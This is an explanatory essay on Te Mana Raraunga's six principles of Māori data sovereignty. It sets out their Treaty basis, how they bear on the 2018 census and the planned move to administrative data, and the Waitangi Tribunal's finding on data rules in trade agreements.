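# Te Mana Raraunga's Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty: what they say and how they have been read

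## The network, its 2018 brief and the terms it uses

Te Mana Raraunga's *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018), a brief of well under a thousand words published that October, sets out six principles on who should control data that concerns Māori, the Indigenous people of Aotearoa New Zealand, and what anyone who holds such data owes to the people it describes. Te Mana Raraunga is a network of Māori researchers and data practitioners whose name combines *mana* (authority) and *raraunga* (data). West (2025), in *Transforming data ecosystems in Aotearoa New Zealand*, traces the influence of the principles as far as the policies of the Health Research Council, the country's main funder of health research. West, who sits on the network's working group, also concedes that organisations adopt the principles voluntarily, at the discretion of whoever already holds the data. The network asserts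 an inherent right to control, but no law obliges anyone to follow its brief, and readers have differed over how to interpret this.

### Kin groups and key terms

Māori social groups are based on descent. An extended family is a whānau; related whānau make up a hapū, and hapū make up an iwi, or tribe. West's glossary defines the hapū as the primary political unit of traditional Māori society and an iwi as a larger people with a common ancestor and, often, a distinct territory. Many people belong to several such groups. Te Mana Raraunga's *The People Involved* lists four affiliations for Tahu Kukutai, a demographer who helped found the network. One person's census form can therefore interest several groups, and phrases in the brief such as "Māori shall decide" do not specify whether an individual, a whānau, a hapū, an iwi or some national body decides.

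Tikanga is the customary system of values and correct practice. *Mana Raraunga*, a report from the national academy, Royal Society Te Apārangi, argues that tikanga should guide how people handle different kinds of information in the digital world because it already does so in the physical one. Mātauranga Māori is the body of knowledge passed down from Māori ancestors, together with its world view and its creative and cultural practice. A taonga is anything that people prize, including resources, ideas and techniques as well as heirlooms. The word carries legal and political weight because it appears in the Treaty of Waitangi.

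### The Treaty and its two texts

Rangatira (chiefs) and representatives of the British Crown signed the Treaty in 1840. The Māori text, te Tiriti o Waitangi, is not an exact translation of the English one. According to 1News' *Te Tiriti* (2024), nine copies were taken around the country for signature, only one of them in English. Te Papa, the national museum, counts 39 rangatira who signed the English version; most signed the Māori one.

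Each text has three articles. In article 1 of the English text, the chiefs cede "all the rights and powers of sovereignty" to Queen Victoria. According to Te Ara's *Māori- and English-language versions*, the Māori text instead gives her *te kāwanatanga katoa*, the governance of the land. Article 2 of the Māori text guarantees the chiefs *te tino rangatiratanga*, the exercise of chieftainship, over their lands, villages and all their taonga. The English article 2 promises them "exclusive and undisturbed possession" of lands, forests, estates and fisheries. This is a promise about property, while the Māori article is about authority and covers a wider class of things. Article 3 differs less between the languages and gives Māori the same rights as British subjects.

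According to Archives New Zealand's *Ngā kōrero i te Tiriti o Waitangi reo Pākehā, reo Māori hoki*, some historians think *tino rangatiratanga* or *mana* would have translated "sovereignty" better than *kāwanatanga* did. If they are right, article 2 of the Māori text leaves the chiefs much the same authority that article 1 of the English text takes from them. But NZHistory, the government's history site, and Te Ara, the national encyclopedia, both say the spoken discussion before the signings may have mattered more than the differences between the two texts.

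Parliament set up the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 to inquire into claims by Māori that they have been harmed by acts or omissions of the Crown, meaning the New Zealand state, that breach the principles of the Treaty. The Tribunal's *Signing of te Tiriti* explains that its statute also requires it to decide issues raised by the differences between the texts. 1News reports that in 2014 the Tribunal found that Māori never ceded sovereignty. The Tribunal can investigate, report and recommend, but its findings generally do not bind the government, and the courts have not always described the Treaty as it does. In 1987 the Court of Appeal treated the Treaty as an exchange in which the Crown acquired sovereignty and undertook to protect rangatiratanga. An appeal to te Tiriti therefore has force in New Zealand politics, and some in law, but it does not settle who controls a given thing.

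The network's six principles are a different list from the "principles of the Treaty", which the Tribunal and the courts have derived from both texts and which many statutes mention.

### From a workshop in Canberra to a charter

The network grew out of a workshop in Canberra in July 2015. According to Kukutai and Taylor's *Data sovereignty for indigenous peoples*, the workshop brought together scholars, officials and representatives of Indigenous organisations from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia and a research centre at the Australian National University sponsored it. National governments and multinational companies had dominated debate about data sovereignty and treated it as a matter of legal jurisdiction. The participants in Canberra asked what the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples implied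 for the collection, ownership and use of data. Kukutai and Taylor write that statistics on an Indigenous *population* may serve people's rights as citizens but do not express the rights that Indigenous *peoples* hold as peoples, a distinction that recurs in everything the network later wrote.

For the New Zealanders, the question applied to the Integrated Data Infrastructure (IDI), a store of linked personal records run by Stats NZ, the national statistics agency. Stats NZ matches people across tax, health, education, justice, corrections, migration, benefit and tenancy files, along with the census and several surveys. It then removes their names, so that approved researchers can follow an anonymous individual across agencies' files. In an appendix to Te Mana Raraunga's *Māori Data Sovereignty Network Charter*, the founders wrote that it was not yet clear how the IDI would benefit Māori,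 or what would enable Māori to govern the Māori data in it.

Anonymity meets only part of this concern. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Te Mana Raraunga accepts that users cannot identify individuals in the IDI and that Stats NZ controls access strictly. It adds that these controls do not cover records that an agency links internally, and that many Māori fear these records will be used for surveillance. Removing names also does not prevent every harm. A table of hospital admissions by iwi identifies nobody but still describes the iwi. In its *TMR Statement on Social and Cultural License*, the network argues that an individual's trust in how personal data is handled is not enough to show whether a group is comfortable with the use of data about it.

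The founders also expected the IDI to replace the census eventually, and in 2025 the government announced that it would end the traditional count and rely on administrative records. Although the founders were wary of the system, Te Mana Raraunga's *Update* (2016) records that Stats NZ had selected the network for a pilot project to add iwi territories to the IDI, with maps that iwi would validate, so that iwi could use the data.

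Participants in an inaugural hui (meeting) at Hopuhopu on 19 October 2015 accepted the formation of Te Mana Raraunga and discussed the contents of a charter. A second hui, at Papakura Marae in Auckland, approved the charter on 5 April 2016. *Our Data, Our Sovereignty, Our Future*, the network's home page, gives both dates and still includes the charter's definitions.

### Three meanings of data sovereignty

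Those definitions distinguish three kinds of data sovereignty. *Data sovereignty*, in its usual sense, means that data is subject to the laws of the nation where it is stored. *Indigenous data sovereignty* means that data is subject to the laws of the nation it comes from. *Māori data sovereignty* holds that Māori data should be subject to Māori governance.

If a clinic in Rotorua keeps a Māori patient's record on a server in Sydney, the record is subject to Australian law under the usual definition of data sovereignty. If an American company owns the server, United States law applies too. Royal Society Te Apārangi notes that the Cloud Act of 2018 covers data that American companies hold anywhere in the world. Under the Indigenous definition, the law of the patient's own nation applies wherever the server is. This is easiest to picture where Indigenous nations make their own data laws, as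 many Tribal Nations in the United States do for research data. The Royal Society finds that New Zealand has no legal framework that properly recognises Māori rights in data.

The Māori definition refers to governance where the other two refer to laws, and it contains the word "should". The usual definition describes which country's law applies, whereas the Māori one is a demand on institutions that, for the most part, already hold the data.

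### Members and mandate

The network is open to Māori and iwi data users, technology providers, researchers, policymakers and planners, businesses, service providers and community advocates, if they share its charter. Te Mana Raraunga's *Join Our Network* has the full list. Volunteers run the network. A working group, Te Pokapū, oversees its programme, and former members advise it. Most of the current group hold university posts. The group writes submissions on draft laws and policies, always starting from the six principles. On Te Mana Raraunga's *Submissions* page, the group acknowledges that it often has no time to ask the 800 people on the mailing list for their views.

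Iwi have not given the network a mandate, and the founders did not claim one. In the charter they offered their members' expertise for governing particular datasets "in the absence of mandated Māori governance entities", and they undertook to support protocols for iwi authority over data. Kirikowhai Mikaere, then a member of Te Pokapū, introduced the network and its draft charter to the Iwi Chairs Forum, a national gathering of iwi leaders, in February 2016. By that winter the leaders had established a data group of their own, and Te Mana Raraunga supported "separate but related advocacy" by the two groups. Te Mana Raraunga's *Update* (2017) lists Mikaere both as a member of Te Pokapū and as head of the iwi group's technical advisers. The iwi group is now the Data Iwi Leaders Group, and its operational arm is Te Kāhui Raraunga.

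In its statement on social and cultural licence, Te Mana Raraunga argued that where data can represent a group, such as a whānau, hapū or iwi, the group's consent through mandated structures is the better measure of acceptance. By that standard, the network's support for a project cannot replace the agreement of an iwi whose data the project uses.

Members were still working on this relationship ten years after the founding. On 10 February 2025 they met at the University of Waikato to discuss strategy. According to Te Mana Raraunga's *Gatherings*, they wanted tikanga, values and community to come first, and they thought the network should consider its structure and its relationship with Te Kāhui Raraunga. They valued the network for brokering connections. They asked it to keep making policy submissions and holding the Crown to account, and to publicise more cases in which Māori data sovereignty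 had worked. The network says the meeting renewed it.

### The brief as a document

Before the brief, members worked from the charter and had used it to develop a checklist for auditing data-sharing agreements. The brief came out in October 2018, during a dispute about official statistics. That July the network had warned that the year's census was missing Māori, and in October it also made a submission on the review of the Statistics Act. Stats NZ later confirmed that it had collected individual forms from only 68.2 per cent of Māori, down from 85.5 per cent in 2013. The network repeated these figures in a press release archived on its *Public Statements & Newsletters* page.

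The brief opens with three definitions. It defines *Māori data* as information or knowledge that is digital or could be digitised, and that is about or from Māori people or their language, culture, resources or environments. "About or from" makes this very broad. A tax record in the IDI qualifies, and so does a recording of a song or a paper register that somebody could scan. On a plain reading, a regional council's measurements of a river an iwi has ties to also qualify, even if no Māori helped take them.

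The brief defines *Māori data sovereignty* as the inherent rights and interests that Māori have in the collection, ownership and application of Māori data. The wording closely follows a phrase in Kukutai and Taylor's 2016 chapter, which has "inherent and inalienable" where the brief has only "inherent". The brief uses *Māori data governance* for the means by which Māori control their data in practice, such as laws, policies, guiding principles, decision-making bodies and ways of holding people to account. On these definitions, an agency that gives Māori seats on its data board adds to Māori data governance but does not grant Māori data sovereignty, because the rights exist whether or not the agency acts. A footnote traces these rights to the status of Māori as an Indigenous people and their relationships with land, water and the natural world, and treats te Tiriti and the United Nations declaration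 as recognising them.

The six principles follow, each titled with a Māori concept and an English gloss: rangatiratanga (authority), whakapapa (relationships), whanaungatanga (obligations), kotahitanga (collective benefit), manaakitanga (reciprocity) and kaitiakitanga (guardianship). Each principle has two or three short clauses, sixteen in all. Nine of the clauses use the word "shall", as a statute or contract would, but the brief has no complaints procedure and names no body to enforce it. It also does not settle who acts for Māori. The charter often refers to hapū and iwi, but the brief uses the word "iwi" only once and never uses "hapū" or "whānau".

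The six concepts are older than the brief. They appear in the charter, in a diagram that puts whanaungatanga, rangatiratanga and kotahitanga under *mana* (governance) and whakapapa, manaakitanga and kaitiakitanga under *mahi* (operations). The network dropped that division when it wrote the sixteen clauses, which date from October 2018. Some papers cite the principles as "2016", which is the year of the charter.

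## What the six principles ask, and the tikanga behind them

The founders called the charter's diagram of the six concepts the Mana-Mahi framework. *Mahi* means work, and the framework separates governance, or who decides and on whose behalf, from the daily work of documenting data, treating people well and looking after what they have entrusted. By this framework, a hospital that keeps careful records and treats Māori patients courteously, but alone makes every decision about their data, has attended only to the daily work.

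The founders had assigned rangatiratanga to governance and kaitiakitanga to operations. The network's sixteen clauses depart from this division by putting storage, an operational matter, under rangatiratanga and decisions about who may see data, a governance matter, under kaitiakitanga. The clauses also differ in strength, so a data holder needs to read the qualifying words as closely as the titles.

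### Rangatiratanga: authority

In its charter, Te Mana Raraunga describes rangatiratanga, the chiefly authority that te Tiriti guarantees, as an aspiration to control one's own affairs and to influence what happens within iwi boundaries, especially where it could affect people or the environment. Rangatiratanga is a people's authority over what concerns it. The gloss "authority" loses this meaning, because in ordinary English a government statistician also has authority over data.

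Under clause 1.1, Māori have an inherent right to control Māori data and "Māori data ecosystems" at every stage from creation to reuse. The clause has no exceptions, so even a lawful holder should not decide alone what to do with such data. Unlike the brief, Te Mana Raraunga's earlier *Māori Data Audit Tool* (2016), a checklist for data-sharing agreements, distinguishes degrees of control. It gives a Māori or iwi organisation exclusive rights in Indigenous knowledge, rights shared with agencies in clinical information, and interests shared with agencies in research and audit.

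Clause 1.2 requires decisions about physical and virtual storage to enhance control for current and future generations, and requires holders to keep Māori data in New Zealand "whenever possible". The network does not define "possible", so a holder that finds overseas storage much cheaper could argue that it had no practical choice. It would find the requirement to enhance control harder to avoid. Royal Society Te Apārangi points out that the Cloud Act applies even to an American-owned warehouse in New Zealand. Storing data there therefore meets the location requirement but may do little for Māori control.

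Under clause 1.3, Māori have a right to relevant data that supports self-determination and effective self-governance. An agency can fall short by collecting too little data or refusing to share it, even if it never misuses any.

The founders also wrote that Māori can express rangatiratanga through OCAP, the Canadian First Nations principles of ownership, control, access and possession. The First Nations Information Governance Centre holds the OCAP trademark. The founders summarised OCAP as First Nations control over how data is collected in their communities and how it is used. OCAP does not appear in the brief. Its clause 1.1 covers control and access, but ownership appears only in the definition of Māori data sovereignty, and the clause on storage comes closest to possession.

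Maui Hudson, a founding member of the network, kept all four headings in a scale of weak to strong practice. Hudson (2019), in *Māori Data Sovereignty*, a set of lecture slides, added further rows, including one for consent:

| | Weak | Minimal | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Māori data not recognised | Māori interests recognised | Māori govern the data | Māori own the data |
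| Control | Holder considers risks to Māori | Māori sit on the access committee | Māori protocols for access | Māori access committee |
| Access | No specific arrangement | Summary data about one's own group | Raw data on request | Full copies |
| Possession | Overseas, poor regulation | Overseas, strong regulation | In New Zealand | In a Māori repository |
| Consent | None | Individual, for general use | Individual, for a specific use | Individual and collective |

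Storage in New Zealand, which the network requests "whenever possible", reaches only the third of Hudson's four grades.

### Whakapapa and whanaungatanga: relationships and obligations

The charter explains whanaungatanga and whakapapa together. *Whanaunga* are relatives, and whanaungatanga expresses the view that relationships between people, the natural world and spiritual powers "are everything". Whakapapa, or genealogy, is the evidence for those relationships and identifies what kind each one is. The two concepts form a single principle in the 2016 checklist.

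When the network separated whakapapa and whanaungatanga in the brief, it translated whakapapa as "relationships", the charter's word for whanaungatanga. That translation leaves out descent, the traceable order in which one thing comes from another. The network restores this meaning in clause 2.1, where it states that all data has a whakapapa and translates the word as "genealogy". Metadata, the descriptive information kept with a dataset, should therefore record at minimum the data's provenance, the purpose and context of its collection, and the parties involved. A spreadsheet of children's test scores that no longer shows who tested them, or why, fails this standard.

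Clause 2.2 uses "shall" rather than the "should" of clause 2.1, and requires holders to collect and code Māori data in categories that put Māori needs and aspirations first. The network reasons that communities and iwi get more use from data they can disaggregate, or break down into smaller groups. An agency that records only "Māori" or "non-Māori" cannot tell an iwi how its own people are doing. Clause 2.3 concerns later generations, who live with the consequences of present decisions. Protecting them from harm should be a key goal of Māori data governance, though the network sets no test for how far ahead a holder must think.

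Glossing whanaungatanga as "obligations" leaves out the kinship from which the duty comes. The English word also covers a contractor's obligations, most of which end with the contract.

Under clause 3.1, holders need to balance the rights, risks and benefits of individuals, including their privacy, with those of the groups they belong to. Collective Māori rights will prevail "in some contexts", but the network does not list those contexts or name anyone to identify them. A holder therefore cannot treat either an individual's wishes or a group's as always final. The Privacy Act 2020 does not help holders strike this balance because, as Royal Society Te Apārangi notes, it has no provisions to protect the rights of groups.

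Hudson proposes that individuals consent to having their data included in a collection, and that collectives govern how people use that collection. A patient could keep her record out of a research database, but if she agreed to include it, she would not be authorising every later study on behalf of her iwi.

Clause 3.2 makes anyone responsible for creating, collecting, analysing, managing, securing or sharing Māori data accountable to the communities, groups and individuals the data come from. This includes an analyst who receives the file third-hand. What accountability involves in practice remains open; it could mean a report, a meeting or a right to complain.

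### Kotahitanga: collective benefit

*Kotahi* means one. The founders described kotahitanga as a collective vision and unity of purpose that still recognises the mana of rangatira from individual hapū and iwi. The gloss "collective benefit" describes a possible result of unity but leaves out the unity itself and the qualification about individual hapū and iwi. That qualification matters whenever a national body offers to speak for all of them.

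Clause 4.1 requires data ecosystems that enable Māori to benefit individually and collectively. A data holder must therefore consider benefit when it designs a system, though "enable" does not mean "guarantee". By February 2019, an international group on Indigenous data sovereignty had begun its draft principles, which Hudson reproduces, with a nearly identical sentence.

The network states in clause 4.2 that Māori data sovereignty requires a Māori workforce to create, manage and govern data, but it does not say who should provide the training or pay for it. In clause 4.3 it calls for supporting connections between Māori and other Indigenous peoples so that they can share strategies and resources. A local clinic could do little about this, but a research funder or a national statistics agency could do a lot.

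### Manaakitanga: reciprocity

In the charter, manaakitanga is a duty to host and protect others, from one's own kin groups to the wider community and the natural world. The founders added that it depends on Māori being able to live as Māori, with good health and education, work and liveable incomes, and that ethical use of data could contribute to these. A host's care for a guest is wider than the exchange suggested by "reciprocity", in which a researcher takes data and gives back findings. The two clauses under this heading concern respect and consent.

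Under clause 5.1, the collection, use and interpretation of data must uphold the dignity of Māori communities, groups and individuals. Analysts should actively avoid work that stigmatises or blames Māori. The 2016 checklist similarly recommended "a development focus rather than a deprivation focus". Accuracy alone does not satisfy this clause, because a table of truancy rates by ethnicity may be accurate and still lead readers to blame Māori families.

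Clause 5.2, the broadest demand in the brief, requires free, prior and informed consent to underpin the collection and use of "all data from or about Māori". The United Nations uses this term for agreement that an Indigenous people gives without pressure, before a project begins and with knowledge of what it involves. The network does not specify whether the individual or the group must consent; Hudson's strongest grade includes both.

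The next sentence is milder and requires stronger governance to balance "less defined types of consent". The network gives no examples, but the broad permission on a hospital admission form is presumably one. A holder that cannot show specific consent can therefore give Māori more say over how people use the data instead of deleting it.

### Kaitiakitanga: guardianship

The founders described kaitiakitanga as the responsibility of hapū and iwi to be effective stewards, and wrote that kaitiaki (guardians) "have a social contract" and are responsible to the communities they serve. The English gloss does not convey this accountability, and it may mislead data holders, such as agencies, into thinking they are the guardians of whatever is on their servers. Clause 6.1 obliges them to store and transfer Māori data in ways that strengthen the capacity of Māori to be the guardians. The founders considered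 identifying appropriate guardians a key task, which the brief leaves to others.

Clause 6.2 requires tikanga, kawa (protocols) and mātauranga to underpin the protection, access and use of Māori data. Kawa differs from one iwi to another, so a data holder will need advice from people who know the relevant practice.

In clause 6.3 the network states that Māori shall decide which Māori data has controlled access (tapu) and which has open access (noa). Tapu describes people, places and things that are set apart and restricted, while noa describes what is ordinary and unrestricted. Unlike the clauses on storage and collective rights, this one has no softening phrase. Read literally, it would require an agency that publishes datasets openly by default to ask Māori first.

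Hudson's slides include a more graded model, with ten questions about the data, its use and its users. The model treats tapu as a question of how sensitive the data is, and noa as a question of how accessible it should be. If the answers indicate high sensitivity, Māori should control the data or govern it in partnership. At medium sensitivity, the holder may consult Māori or simply disclose the use to them, and data of low sensitivity can be open. An agency with thousands of datasets could use such a model. But the result depends on who does the scoring, and under clause 6.3 that would have to be Māori.

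### The 2018 census

Stats NZ adopted a digital-first strategy for the 2018 census. Individual forms were returned by 68.2 per cent of Māori, compared with 83.3 per cent of the whole population. The objections in Te Mana Raraunga's *Statement on 2018 New Zealand Census of Population and Dwellings* (2018), issued that July, correspond closely to the clauses the network published three months later.

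Several of them concerned the supply of good data, the subject of clauses 1.3 and 2.2. Many iwi keep registers of members but cannot afford comprehensive surveys, so the census is their only reliable source of data about their people. Iwi use the counts in negotiations with the Crown, and figures from the 2001 census were the basis for dividing fisheries assets among them. The number of people of Māori descent also helps determine how many Māori seats there are in Parliament, so a poor count could leave Māori with fewer. In April 2019 Te Mana Raraunga, in a release with the same title, called the limitations of the data "an unacceptable brake" on Māori wellbeing.

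Stats NZ filled the gaps with 2013 census answers and other government records, including birth registrations and health and education enrolments. According to Te Mana Raraunga's *Statement on 2018 New Zealand Census of Population and Dwellings* (July 2019), 23 per cent of the Māori in the final dataset came from such sources, compared with 8 per cent of Europeans. Stats NZ still failed to produce official iwi data.

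The network also objected to this remedy. It argued in 2018 that people's answers about ethnicity and iwi change between censuses, and that a 2013 form could not record affiliation with any of the more than 20 groups Stats NZ had since added to its iwi list. It also questioned whether a Crown agency should decide, even statistically, who is Māori, since the right to identify oneself includes the right to decline. Many people might not know that Stats NZ keeps their names and addresses to link their census forms to other records. Members had urged the agency to engage with Māori communities before it filled gaps in this way, but received no reply. These objections relate to the clauses on context (2.1), accountability (3.2) and consent (5.2), and to the right to control in clause 1.1.

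The two sets of objections are hard to satisfy together. If Stats NZ had left the gaps, it would have respected the limits of people's consent but published figures with many Māori missing. It improved the coverage by filling them with records that people had supplied for other purposes. An independent panel later judged the electoral counts and the national data on Māori ethnicity to be of acceptable quality. Te Mana Raraunga's *Public Statements & Newsletters* records that the network welcomed that finding but still called the matching of records "definitely inconsistent with the principle of indigenous data sovereignty". The better national figures partly met clause 2.2 but did not address clause 5.2.

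A full set of census forms would not have met the first sentence of clause 5.2 either, because the law compels people to fill in the census and their consent is therefore not free. For official statistics, the clause's protection has to come mainly from its second sentence, on stronger governance. The network's main request in 2018, for a Māori group to govern Māori data across the whole system of official statistics, fits that reading. Te Mana Raraunga's *Statement on Independent Review of New Zealand's 2018 Census* (2019) added that agencies must tell whānau clearly how they use their data, and proposed investment in data systems led by Māori and iwi.

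### The end of the traditional count

On 18 June 2025 the Statistics Minister, Shane Reti, announced that from 2030 population statistics would come mainly from records that agencies already hold, supplemented by smaller annual surveys. This would make the emergency measure of 2018 the normal method. 1News' *Five-yearly census to be scrapped* (2025) lists tax, education and health data among the sources. Te Mana Raraunga issued a public statement on the decision that month. 1News' *Scrapping the Census* (2025) summarises the network's general position that data is a living taonga that Māori must govern under te Tiriti.

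Four of its members gave their own view in *Scrapping the national census raises data sovereignty and surveillance fears for Māori* (Greaves, Tarapa-Dewes and colleagues, 2025). They accepted that the change was "not necessarily bad in principle", given rising costs and falling participation. They wanted it to have proper resources and to honour both te Tiriti and the agreement between Stats NZ and iwi leaders on data, but they doubted that either would happen.

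A founding member of the network was more sceptical in comments to the Science Media Centre. The Netherlands runs a cheap census from records, the member said, but it has high-quality municipal registers, a public that understands how officials use them, and a government that does not collect ethnicity data, none of which is true of New Zealand. However, RNZ (2025) reports that an official impact statement from that April had found the existing census was already failing Māori and other minorities.

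In March 2026, the government introduced the *Data and Statistics (Census) Amendment Bill* to make the change. The bill would move the next census from 2028 to 2030 and require the Government Statistician to engage with Māori about it at least every three years. In its April submission, Te Mana Raraunga asked for further and more frequent engagement with Māori data experts, an independent review of the plan and its methods, and an immediate review of how officials would calculate the Māori electoral population. The Green Party, which opposed the bill, reported that Te Mana Raraunga saw potential benefits in the new approach but was not ready to give up the in-person census.

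A majority of the select committee recommended the bill in July. Stats NZ had promised a panel of outside experts to assess the data and methods, but the panel would not revisit the decision to change. Labour and the Greens refused to support the bill. The change needs votes from three-quarters of MPs because the census helps determine electoral boundaries. Farrar (2026), in *We may have a census after all*, quotes a report in The Post that the bill was unlikely to progress before that year's election. Existing law still requires a count every five years, and interest.co.nz's *Statistics NZ is expected to carry out a 2028 census* (2026) describes the agency as still bound to hold one despite funding concerns.

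Meanwhile, the government is expanding its use of administrative records. New Zealand Government's *Cross-government plan to deliver stronger data* (2026), published in August, announces three years of work to make agencies' records, including records of ethnicity, more complete and accurate for official statistics. More complete ethnicity records would help to meet clause 2.2, but the announcement contains nothing about consent or Māori governance.

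## The Treaty claim and how government has answered it

The August 2026 plan treats improving records about Māori as the Crown's job alone. Te Mana Raraunga objects because of where it thinks authority over those records comes from. Officials, ministers and the Waitangi Tribunal have accepted different parts of the network's argument.

### From Indigenous status to a right over data

Before 1840, Māori governed their own people, lands and knowledge, and the network bases data rights on that authority. On this view, the Crown recognised that Māori already had this authority when it guaranteed *te tino rangatiratanga* in article 2 of te Tiriti. The United Nations declaration recognises comparable rights for Indigenous peoples everywhere, and its article 31 covers control over cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. People now record much of this heritage and knowledge in databases, so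 the network argues that the authority should extend to the data.

On the network's account, te Tiriti did not create the right, so Parliament could not reduce the right by reducing the Treaty's place in law. It could only remove a means of enforcing it. This makes the claim durable but gives it little legal force. New Zealand voted against the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007 and endorsed it in 2010. In their 2023 coalition agreement, the National and New Zealand First parties denied that the declaration binds the country.

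Brown, Wilson and colleagues (2024) argue in *Māori Algorithmic Sovereignty* that Māori data is a taonga because it consists of observations of the world and is a source of information about Māori people, language and environments. They conclude that the Crown has a duty to protect Māori rights in data, since article 2 guarantees Māori authority over their taonga.

The argument's weak point is the inference that data about a taonga are themselves a taonga. A recording of an ancestor's song plausibly qualifies, but electricity readings from a marae, a communal meeting place, are much harder to describe that way. Both are Māori data under the brief's definition. Brown and colleagues also make a milder claim, that all data have "the potential" to be taonga, and attribute it to the Tribunal. This claim is easier to defend, but somebody then has to decide which datasets qualify. Under clause 6.3,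 on restricted and open data, that would presumably be Māori.

### Pairing two sets of principles

Brown and colleagues also match the network's six principles with three principles of the Treaty that a Royal Commission on Social Policy identified in 1988:

| Treaty principle | Article | Data principles |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership | 1 | Manaakitanga, whakapapa |
| Protection | 2 | Rangatiratanga, kaitiakitanga |
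| Participation | 3 | Whanaungatanga, kotahitanga |

Some of these pairs match well. Kaitiakitanga concerns guarding what others have entrusted, which is close to protection. The call for a Māori data workforce under kotahitanga is a call for participation.

Rangatiratanga fits less well under protection, because protection is a duty that the Crown performs for Māori, whereas clause 1.1 claims a right for Māori to exercise control themselves. An agency could protect a database perfectly and still make every decision about it. Whanaungatanga is also an awkward fit under participation. Brown and colleagues derive participation from the equal rights of individual citizens in article 3, but clause 3.1 allows collective rights to prevail over individual ones in some contexts. The whakapapa clause on future harm would fit better under protection than under partnership.

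The result also depends on which list of Treaty principles one uses. Brown and colleagues mention that the Ministry of Health works with five, the first of which is tino rangatiratanga, so the network's first principle would have an exact counterpart on that list. The pairing is useful for showing officials that the network's six principles address duties they already acknowledge. However, it reverses the network's reasoning if it is read as deriving the six from the Treaty. Brown and colleagues write that two of them "stem from" the Treaty principle of participation, while the network treats the rights as older than the Treaty.

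### The Tribunal's finding on digital trade

The Tribunal has approached data through the protection of knowledge. In its 2011 report on the Wai 262 claim, which dealt with mātauranga Māori, it found that the Crown needed to involve Māori better when making international agreements.

A later inquiry, Wai 2522, examined the Crown's conduct over such an agreement. It began in 2016 with claims about the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade deal that eleven countries signed in revised form in 2018 as the CPTPP. Mediation settled the complaints about secrecy and engagement, and the final stage concerned only data sovereignty and whether the agreement's e-commerce chapter was consistent with the Treaty.

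Two rules in that chapter bear directly on clause 1.2, in which the network asks holders to keep Māori data in New Zealand whenever possible. The first generally requires governments to let businesses send information across borders. The second bars a government from requiring a company to keep its computing facilities in the country as a condition of doing business there. A third rule limits when governments can demand access to software source code.

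A company can still follow clause 1.2 voluntarily, but Parliament would have difficulty making it compulsory. For example, a law requiring foreign insurers to keep their Māori customers' records in Auckland would breach the second rule unless an exception applied. The chapter does not cover government procurement or information that a government holds, so it gives Stats NZ no reason to store the IDI overseas.

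The Crown relied on the exceptions. One allows measures that serve a legitimate public policy objective, and another allows New Zealand to treat Māori more favourably, including to meet its Treaty obligations. The Waitangi Tribunal (2021) held that the risks to Māori interests were significant, that relying on exceptions fell short of active protection, and that the Crown had breached the principles of partnership and active protection. The Tribunal also considered the Crown too passive in setting its negotiating position by preserving existing policy and earlier agreements.

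The Tribunal was also concerned about "regulatory chill", in which a government avoids making a rule because a trading partner might challenge it. For example, a future minister might drop a plan for local storage without learning whether the exceptions would have covered it. According to the *Wai 2522 E-commerce Report* (2022), a briefing by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, the Tribunal called this risk material but accepted that it was hard to quantify.

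The taonga at issue in the finding was mātauranga Māori, not all Māori data. The Waitangi Tribunal reasoned that the way people govern the digital domain affects the integrity of mātauranga Māori. MFAT takes the findings to mean that data can record mātauranga and "in some cases" can be a taonga. That reasoning clearly covers a digital archive of an iwi's oral histories, but it does not obviously cover a Māori taxpayer's income record. Brown and colleagues cite the Tribunal's 2016 report for the broader claim that all Māori data is taonga, although the inquiry did not address data sovereignty until its final stage.

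The Tribunal also did not endorse the network's claim, in clause 1.1, that Māori have the right to control their data. Under its approach, they have a right to negotiate over it. The Tribunal considered mātauranga Māori too central to Māori identity to be readily balanced against trade objectives or other citizens' interests. It said the Crown should not decide the matter alone, but that Māori could not resolve questions of data sovereignty alone either. It said the two Treaty partners should settle the level of protection through dialogue in good faith.

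The Tribunal found a breach but made no recommendations, which it acknowledged was perhaps novel. It refused the claimants' request to suspend negotiations on e-commerce, noting that the Crown had changed its position during the inquiry and set up new ways of working with Māori. One was Ngā Toki Whakarururanga, a trade body that grew out of the mediation and succeeded the claimants. Its *Mātauranga Māori, Data and Digital Trade* draws a stronger conclusion from the Tribunal's finding: rangatiratanga and kaitiakitanga require systems of Māori data governance, New Zealand lacks them, and the trade rules restrict Māori from adopting them later.

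### The Crown's response and the cost of local storage

In September 2022, officials proposed that the Crown acknowledge the report, keep talking to Māori about digital trade and write to the claimants. They saw no need for a public announcement. They pointed to at least 35 meetings with Ngā Toki Whakarururanga since the report and argued that regulatory chill had not occurred.

They also pointed to changes in two new agreements. The deal with the United Kingdom provided for an early review of its digital chapter. The deal with the European Union went further and recognised New Zealand's ability to promote and protect Māori rights and interests in digital trade. According to MFAT, Māori helped draft proposals for both, although the outcomes did not always match what they wanted.

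Ngā Toki Whakarururanga credited the officials with trying, but its co-convenor Moana Maniapoto, in Scoop's *NZ-UK Free Trade Agreement*, called much of the British deal "just symbolic" and said its Māori trade chapter had "no teeth". The group acknowledged progress in the European deal but disputed that it complied with the Treaty.

Stirling, reporting for Farmers Weekly in early 2022, quoted an unnamed Wellington insider who said a local storage requirement would impose costs on British financial firms. Britain might then ask for something in return, such as better access to the New Zealand market. Ministers had considered rewriting the e-commerce chapter but did not want New Zealand's exporters to fall behind Australia's, whose government had just completed its own deal.

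Some Māori shared this concern. Chris Insley, who chaired Te Taumata, another Māori body that advises on trade, wanted ministers to sign. He thought Māori should pursue the data claims over the longer term, without delaying gains for Māori who owned export businesses or needed jobs on farms. Insley's point is harder to dismiss than the warnings of unnamed negotiators, because it concerns a conflict between Māori interests. A source close to Ngā Toki Whakarururanga told Stirling that Māori considered control of data fundamental to the self-determination the Treaty promised.

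The cost of local storage would depend on how much data the rule covers. A lawyer told Stirling that nobody had clearly defined which data counted as mātauranga Māori, and that the category might include health records. A rule for archives of traditional knowledge would affect few foreign companies, but one that used the brief's definition of Māori data would affect every bank with Māori customers, and a bank could not easily separate those customers' records from everyone else's.

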